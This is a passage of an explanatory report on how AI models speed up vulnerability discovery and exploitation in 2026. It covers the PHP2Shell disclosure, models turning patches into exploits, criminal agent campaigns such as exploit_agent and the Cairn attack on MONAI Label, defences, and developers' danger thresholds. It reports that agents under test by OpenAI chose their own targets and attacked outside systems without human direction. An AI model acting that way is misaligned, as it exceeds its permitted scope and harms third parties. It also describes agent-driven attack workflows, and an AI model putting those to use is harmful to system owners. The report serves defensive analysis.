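| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several exploit programs |
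| 07:41 | The software company Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |
| Within two hours | Cloudflare has seen hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks |

A consultant who was among those who posted the CVE numbers later apologised and said a contact had told him there was no embargo. Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the fix in advance. Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release, saying he had first consulted several researchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix for more than six hours before most users could install it.

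The foundation's director said no exploitation had been reported before the fix. Amazon's finding doesn't necessarily contradict this, because an attempt on a decoy may have failed. But it suggests that an attacker knew about the flaws at least four days before the release, though Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker learned of them.

Many organisations took their websites offline until they could update. In the UK, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Updating was hard for many users because about 73% of PHP installations ran versions that PHP no longer supported. Mynavi News' *PHP、認証不要のリモートコード実行につながる重大脆弱性2件を修正 全ユーザーに即時更新を呼び掛け* (2026) reports that PHP published minimal patches for three of these versions, but users had to build them into PHP themselves. A month later, more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched,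 according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). Censys put the total at over 50 million exposed servers, while other estimates range from two to five million.

The millions of attempted attacks led to few known break-ins in the first three weeks. An attacker must know the exact version of PHP on a server and get past its randomised memory layout. Most of the exploits posted online didn't work reliably on real systems, according to a researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*. But Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that an outside researcher recorded attackers running code on honeypots. The security company Check Point also found attacks on its own products from 30 October.

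### What PHP2Shell says about rediscovery

Lbath and colleagues describe a PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks. RAND estimates that other people find 5.7% of secret flaws each year. At that rate, even one rediscovery within six weeks would be very unlikely.

Chance of rediscovery in 42 days = 1 − (1 − 0.057)^(42/365) = **0.7%**

At 21.9% a year, the highest of the older estimates, the chance would still be only 2.8%.

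PHP2Shell is only one case, so it can't replace those rates. It became famous partly because several parties found it, while thousands of flaws found by only one party attracted no attention. The discoveries also weren't independent, since Calif and OpenAI were working together and PHP's developers had known about part of the problem for two years. Accounts differ on whether Wiz found the same flaw or a related one with the same cause.

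All three used GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the case look less like a coincidence but rediscovery no less dangerous. If several teams can find the same flaw with one model, an attacker could too. When current models can find a flaw in popular software, it no longer seems safe to assume that nobody else will find it within 90 days.

Linux's maintainers go further and now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public, according to Lbath and colleagues. This rule removes the risk of a leak and lets more people work on the repair. It probably suits bugs that maintainers can fix in a few days, but it would have made the PHP flaws public in August, about ten weeks before there was a fix. Keeping a flaw secret for that long is also difficult. In November, Calif had to disclose Java4Shell early because that flaw had also leaked.

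### How a patch gives away the flaw

Releasing a fix reveals the vulnerability, even if it was kept secret until then. If the new version of the hotel's booking program contains an extra line that rejects codes longer than 16 characters, anyone who compares it with the old version can guess that longer codes were dangerous. The comparison also works on compiled programs, although it takes more skill. Attackers can then use what they learn against hotels that haven't installed the fix.

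Attackers used to need time to turn a patch into an exploit. Of 25 flaws Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues measured how much language models shorten this time. They gave Anthropic's models recent patches and the software from before and after each fix. They ran the models with safeguards switched off and no internet access. They counted a result only if it worked on the old version but not on the fixed one or, for Windows, if a further check tied it to the right flaw.

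| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| Source code available | Yes | No |
| Flaws Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by the next best model | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's machines, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11.

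Each of these exploits is only part of an attack. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits only help someone who already has an account on the machine. Anthropic was also testing and grading its own models. Still, the study shows that an exploit can be ready long before many users have the patch. Public records don't yet show attacks starting sooner after disclosure.

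The restrictions on access to Mythos Preview protect users only as long as no similar model is freely available. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can withdraw it or monitor everyone who runs it. In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on six Firefox releases. Lbath and colleagues report that the model developed attacks against these releases using only information that was public when each one came out.

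Project Zero used to wait up to 30 days after a fix before publishing details of the vulnerability, so that users had time to install the fix. It is dropping this delay because it thinks attackers may be able to use a patch to develop an exploit almost as soon as the patch appears.

### Will the flaws run out?

More fixes make software safer only if they leave attackers with noticeably fewer flaws to use. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier framed this as a question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Each fix removes a real opportunity if they are sparse, but an attacker who loses one flaw can simply use another if they are plentiful. In 2014 the security specialist Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy up zero-days and publish them all, which makes sense only if flaws are sparse.

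The older evidence is mixed. In 2005 Eric Rescorla found no clear sign that mature software was running out of flaws. A year later Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that discoveries in OpenBSD had declined after years of audits. But OpenBSD still contained the 1998 flaw that Mythos Preview reported in 2026. A decline may therefore show only that one search method has found most of the flaws it can.

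AI has revived the dispute. Some practitioners expect the surge to end once people have searched the existing code, a view that Lbath and colleagues trace partly to a report on the 2026 maintainers' summit. Others, including curl's Daniel Stenberg, argue that fixing one bug at a time won't end it. Recorded numbers were still rising in October 2026, with no sign of exhaustion so far. Four weeks after PHP2Shell, for example, PHP's developers fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026), although these affected only unusual setups.

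The surge could also end while flaws remain. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each year people find and fix half of the remaining flaws, after which developers add 100 new ones. The program has 600 flaws after one year and 400 after two, and the number eventually settles at about 200. Discoveries fall from 500 in the first year to about 100 a year. A better model would start another surge, and so would developers writing worse code. The long-run number of flaws therefore depends on how many new ones developers add as well as on how well people search.

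### Which defences have evidence behind them

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences by how well their effects had been measured. These four apply at different stages between writing code and installing a fix.

| Defence | Evidence | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
| Smaller attack surface (less code that an attacker can reach) | Moderate | Removing unneeded parts of the Linux kernel cut its attack surface by 50% to 85% |
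| Automatic updates | Moderate | Half of the vulnerable machines had the patch after 27 days, against 41 with manual updates |
| AI-written patches with human review | Moderate | Maintainers accepted every Linux fix that one agent adapted for older versions, and 69% of another programme's patches |

No study has tested any of these defences against an attacker who uses AI, so the grades may not carry over.

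Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent the mistake in the hotel's booking program, but not injection or a missing login check. The Android result mainly concerns new code, and translating old code is much harder. So far, language models have translated C programs of at most a few thousand lines into safe Rust.

Reducing the attack surface helps even against undiscovered flaws. Several of the known PHP2Shell break-ins involved firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet, so restricting access to those pages would have blocked that route without a patch.

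Automatic updates saved about two weeks in the study, but 27 days is still a long time if an exploit takes hours. Automatic updates also can't help machines whose software no longer gets updates.

AI-written patches help with the shortage of people who can repair software, but a maintainer still has to check them. On one benchmark, a model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities. OpenAI reports that users of its Defense Factory, a repair system for selected partners, reversed 0.53% of the system's fixes. That low rate is encouraging, but a fix that stays in place can still be incomplete.

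A newer approach tries to protect a machine while its owner tests the real patch. In November 2026, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, an open-source tool for Linux. With it, an agent writes a small program, called a shield, that runs in the kernel and blocks the behaviour a particular exploit needs. Once an administrator approves the shield, it can start working without a restart. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) reports that a shield written by OpenAI's Codex blocked a Java4Shell exploit in a controlled experiment. It is too early to know how often shields will miss a variation of an attack or block legitimate users.

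## What attackers have done, and how developers judge the danger

How urgently anyone needs these defences depends partly on what attackers have already done with AI. In March 2026 Mandiant still didn't consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. By November, Google and Amazon had described attacks in which agents carried out much of the work. The known cases differ mainly in how much people did themselves.

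### A way past two-factor authentication

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. Several criminals had planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computers. Google, which didn't name the tool, worked with its maker to fix the vulnerability and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

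Two-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, after the password. The tool's developer had written an exception into the program that contradicted this rule, and the exploit used the exception to skip the second step. An attacker still needed a valid user name and password, and the flaw itself didn't let anyone run code. (Someone who has logged in to an administration tool can usually do a great deal, though.)

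Google's evidence that AI was involved is the exploit script, which had long explanatory comments, a tidy textbook layout, detailed help menus and a CVSS score that a model had apparently made up. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, and doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. The script is much better evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that one found the flaw, because it would look the same if a person had found the flaw and then asked a model for a script. Google adds that language models are good at noticing contradictions of this kind, which makes discovery by AI plausible, but people notice them too.

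Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* that criminals have a reason to use a zero-day quickly and widely, because they have to reveal themselves to their victims to demand money. If AI makes zero-days cheaper for criminals, the result may be short bursts of mass attacks rather than the long, secret use that espionage groups prefer.

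State-linked groups have also asked models for help. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Another group told Gemini it was a security expert and asked for RCE flaws in router software. The groups didn't necessarily get what they asked for.

### Agents and people attacking known flaws

By August 2026, attackers were giving agents longer tasks. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) relays an account from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, of a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran a DeepSeek model as an agent. The agent attacked Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. When the target's settings blocked the attack, the agent looked for other flaws that might work. The attacker tried to break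 into more than 460 targets.

Some of those attempts were autonomous and others manual, so it is hard to tell what the agent achieved. The article links one flaw, in the Tomcat web server, first to the autonomous campaign and then to the attacker's manual work.

Another August attack did involve remote code execution, this time in PaperCut, an Australian program for managing printers. A login bypass and a flaw in how the program loaded code could together let a stranger run code without logging in. Four days after the flaws became public, attackers were apparently using language models to develop and test exploits, choose targets and attack on a large scale, according to Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026). Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports that the campaign reached hundreds of organisations. The flaws were n-days, though, and it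 is unclear how much people did between the steps.

### From a patch to an attack without a person

On 16 November 2026 Google described exploit_agent, a system that can turn a patch into an attack by itself. Analysts found it on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The system compares popular web applications before and after a security fix, works out what the fix repaired, writes an exploit and runs it against websites. It used several language models, some of them running on the operator's own computers.

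The server in this case held the AI system itself, so nobody has to infer AI's role from the style of a script. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a comment in Russian in a configuration file labelled the language model keys as being for "auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google has not said who the operator was.

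It is less clear what the system achieved. The word "pilot" suggests a trial. The server also held data stolen from victims, but the operator may have stolen some of it by other means, because the same server held ordinary scripts for guessing passwords and planting hidden back doors. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that this was the first case her group had identified in which attackers automated everything from finding the flaw to gaining access. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful, describing a system "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in".

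"Finding the flaw" here means working out what a software maker has just repaired. Google says attackers prefer this because an agent has much less to read, mainly two versions of the code and the maker's notes. That fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview could turn Firefox patches into exploits within hours.

Google says agent tools of this kind "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to detect. Many exploits that models write don't work. After the PHP2Shell fix, people posted hundreds that didn't work, and defenders had to check each one.

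### MONAI Label

Amazon has described the clearest known case of attackers' agents finding a zero-day. The flaw was in MONAI Label, a free server program that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models.

Suppose the hotel's booking program saves passport photos in one folder, under whatever file name the visitor supplies. A file name can include an instruction to move to a different folder. Unless the program checks where the file will end up, a stranger can place it anywhere the program is allowed to write. This flaw is called path traversal. MONAI Label had the same flaw in how it handled uploaded images and labels, and by default it didn't require a login, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026).

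The attack began on 8 September 2026. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the operator gave the agents a list of network addresses at East Asian universities and one goal, "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to type commands on a machine. The agents ran on Cairn, a free harness for penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system.

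Most of the agents' attempts failed. They spent about 16 hours on one university's database server, carrying out 148 sequences of actions, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026). Against another university, they collected about 80 real user names from staff directories and research papers, then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of names and passwords.

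Then they came across MONAI Label. They needed about 11 minutes to get from mapping the program's interface to writing a file where they shouldn't have been able to. In a later session, they used the flaw to plant a file that the server then ran, which gave them full control. This was zero-day remote code execution that didn't require an account.

The operator chose the targets and the goal but left the methods to the agents. In a later session, the operator gave them a route into a second university's network, where the same software was running, and told them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes the attacker had entered this network through the same flaw, but hasn't confirmed it.

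Amazon knows this because the operator left Cairn's control panel on the internet without a password. Its analysts could read the prompts, the settings and the history of each run. These are far better evidence than the style of a script. Amazon links the operator to China with only moderate confidence, based on the language of the prompts, the time zone and the choice of targets. It hasn't tied the attack to a named group or a government.

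The account of what the agents did comes from Amazon. MONAI Label's maintainers confirmed the flaw, but that doesn't establish how the attackers found it. According to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day*, Amazon has "high confidence" that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no fix, advisory or earlier mention in vulnerability databases. That shows the flaw wasn't public, but someone may still have known about it.

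The 11-minute figure leaves out nearly a day of failures, and the flaw was a simple mistake in research software that didn't require a login. Finding it probably took much less skill than finding the flaws in OpenBSD or FreeBSD. The case is better evidence that agents can search neglected software with few resources than that attackers now have an agent as capable as Mythos Preview.

The maintainers of MONAI Label added a fix to their public source code on 19 October and published an advisory on 18 November. On 21 November, The Hacker News reported that the newest version available for installation was still 0.8.5, from 2024, which is vulnerable. Mynavi News reports that version 0.8.6, released on 22 November, fixes the flaw. For 34 days, anyone could read the fix in the source code, but users who rely on released versions could not yet install it. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8, and CISA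 has added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to NewsBreak's *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog*. The maintainers advise anyone whose server was exposed to look for suspicious changes to files.

Attackers have used Cairn in other attacks. Palo Alto Networks counted 25 autonomous operations against at least 19 organisations, and the attackers broke into at least ten of those organisations, according to UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found zero-day flaw in 11 minutes*. In one case, the agents altered a voting document on industry standards. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a similar free tool. People with very little technical skill can use it, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

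In the most autonomous case, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 attacked outside systems without human direction. Lbath and colleagues describe how the agents found and exploited unknown flaws in those systems over days to weeks. Both Hugging Face, which was one of the victims, and the research organisation METR independently confirmed this. The agents chose their own targets, unlike those in the university attack, which worked from a list.

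### More zero-days, but no faster attacks

If attackers were using agents widely, it would probably appear in the overall records. Google counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was below an earlier record of 100. The 2025 average was about eight a month, but Google counted 22 in August 2026.

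A month like that is unlikely to be due to chance, but a single month can only suggest a trend. If exploited zero-days appeared independently at a steady rate of eight a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 2,500 years. They don't appear independently, though, because an attacker may chain several flaws and one investigation can uncover a whole set. The count also rises when defenders look harder, and Google revises its counts as older attacks come to light.

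Measures of speed look quite different. The first row of the table comes from Help Net Security, and the other figures come from Lbath and colleagues.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited zero-days per month, counted by Google | 8 (average for 2025) | 22 (August 2026) |
| Median time from CVE record to CISA's list of exploited flaws | 2 to 5 days (each year, 2022–2025) | 2 to 5 days (records up to mid-July 2026) |
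| Median time from CVE record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 days (2020–2025) | 5 days (2026) |
| Mandiant's mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days (2018–2019), 5 days (2023) | −7 days (2025, estimated) |

Mandiant's average is negative because it includes enough attacks on zero-days, which begin before there is a patch. Most of the fall in the average came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't be the main cause.

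The rising count and the steady intervals can both be right. The simplest explanation is that they cover different months. The 2026 figure for CISA's list only includes records through mid-July, before Google's unusual August, the PaperCut campaign and the university break-in.

Attackers may also be using more flaws at the same speed as before. If 25 of 100 attacked flaws were zero-days one year and 50 of 200 the next, zero-days would double but remain a quarter of the total. The share of flaws in the sample that CISA listed on or before the day of the CVE record was between 24% and 30% in each year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend.

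The interval to CISA's list also misses a good deal, because it runs from the public record to the listing, not to the first attack. The MONAI Label flaw got its CVE record in November, so its interval starts two months after the agents used it. An attack that nobody notices never enters the list. And where the median was already between two and five days, it couldn't get much shorter.

Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have absorbed many more severe flaws without slowing down, or that attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale or in ways that public lists capture. The researchers found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. The difference in dates seems the best explanation for now, partly because it will be easy to test. If it is right, records from the second half of 2026 should show either faster attacks or a larger share of zero-days.

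### Where developers draw the line

AI developers define dangerous cyber capability for themselves, and their definitions determine what safeguards a model needs before release. Lbath and colleagues point out that developers also mostly do their own testing for these thresholds.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level by finding and developing working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, using tools but no human help. It can also reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The operator in the university attack gave the agents little more than a goal, but the server required no login, so it wasn't a hardened target.

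OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in September 2026. In the published finding most relevant to zero-days, which noze relayed from OpenAI, experts found that Astra, without its usual safeguards, could use unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers. This is serious evidence because browsers are among the best-defended programs in ordinary use, but it doesn't show on its own that the model could do the same in many other systems or without any human help. OpenAI's later Linux run covered a second well-defended target, but with a different model and only for attackers who already had an account on the machine. A company may also choose the higher level as a precaution, so the classification doesn't prove that Astra meets every part of the definition.

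Anthropic's approach has been less formal, at least in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That version listed the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains among the abilities Anthropic meant to investigate. It mentioned staged access as a possible response but set no cyber threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

If a company publishes a threshold in advance, outsiders know what would count as dangerous, and the company would find it embarrassing to ignore a result that meets the threshold. Deciding model by model lets a company respond to abilities it didn't foresee, but gives outsiders less to hold it to. In both cases the developer judges its own model and earns money if the model goes on sale.

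### How far behind the open-weight models are

Restricting a model helps only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026, on a benchmark of flaws in browser engines. According to Lbath and colleagues, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%.

That is about 49 successes compared with 57. If each model made 410 independent attempts, the uncertainty in the difference is larger than the difference.

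Standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 410 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 410) = 0.023

95% interval for the difference = 2 ± 4.6 percentage points = **−2.6 to +6.6 points**

So Mythos Preview could be clearly better than GLM-5.3 on this test, or slightly worse. The attempts probably weren't independent either, since some flaws are easier to exploit than others. The benchmark also doesn't measure the ability to find flaws, because it supplies known ones. Still, Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate how quickly a free model caught up with Mythos Preview, which it had restricted in April.

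Other estimates of the lag depend on what people compare.

| Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's release against the date partners got Mythos Preview | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 against leading US models, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About 4 months |
| Estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI | 4 to 7 months |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months (5.4 to 10.0) |
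| First documented search of real software without human help, most results right | About 10 months |
| The same, with an expert's precision | About 14 months |

The last two figures are upper bounds because they date the first published result of this kind with an open-weight model, and an attacker who achieved one earlier would have no reason to publish it. The benchmark figure has a different weakness, because a developer can train a model to do well on familiar tests. Four to eight months is probably the sensible range for planning a defence.

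### What a head start is worth

The case for restricting a model is that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about four months, if GLM-5.3 is really its equal. By November, seven months after the restricted release, maintainers had fixed only a quarter of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them after outside review, so most of those flaws were still open when GLM-5.3 became free to download.

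The head start can still be useful, but the choice of partners matters about as much as its length. A company like Mozilla, with its own developers and automatic updates, can do a lot in four months. A research project that hasn't released a new version since 2024 probably can't, and it may not be among the selected partners anyway.

Wide release would let small projects check their own code, and it probably helps explain the many first-time finders in the 2026 records. But people like the operator of exploit_agent, who had connected several leading commercial models to the system, can also use a public model. The company behind a commercial model can at least watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible.

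A middle course is to make a model available but check who is using it, as OpenAI does with its security models. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether identity checks reduce misuse. Thieves can get around the checks by using a real customer's account. Mandiant has handled several cases where attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts to use the language models there. Help Net Security reports that the charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day. Underground shops resell this access. Identity checks probably do more to deter casual misuse than to stop a well-funded group.

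### Who gains more

Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time, with good reason. Developers can search their own source code before release, while an attacker often sees only a running server. One repair can protect every user, and a flaw found before release never endangers anyone. Developers are also reporting more flaws in their own products, which so far supports this expectation.

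Critics answer that defenders also have to get the flaws repaired and the repairs installed, while an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw. Attackers can also check their results more easily, since getting into a server proves that an exploit works.

Security fixes can also help attackers, because each one shows a system like exploit_agent where to look. A software maker that publishes twice as many fixes gives such a system twice as many starting points. This doesn't harm users who update at once, but those who take a month face more n-days than before, and attackers need less skill to exploit them. Costello told Information Age that well-resourced states keep an advantage in long, sophisticated operations, but that AI makes it easier for ordinary criminals to get started.

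Both sides may be right about different defenders. Companies that own their code, have people to fix it and can update their users automatically will probably gain more than their attackers do. Volunteers with a long queue of reports, and organisations running software that nobody maintains, could easily end up worse off, because agents can now search for flaws in programs that no attacker would have spent time on before.
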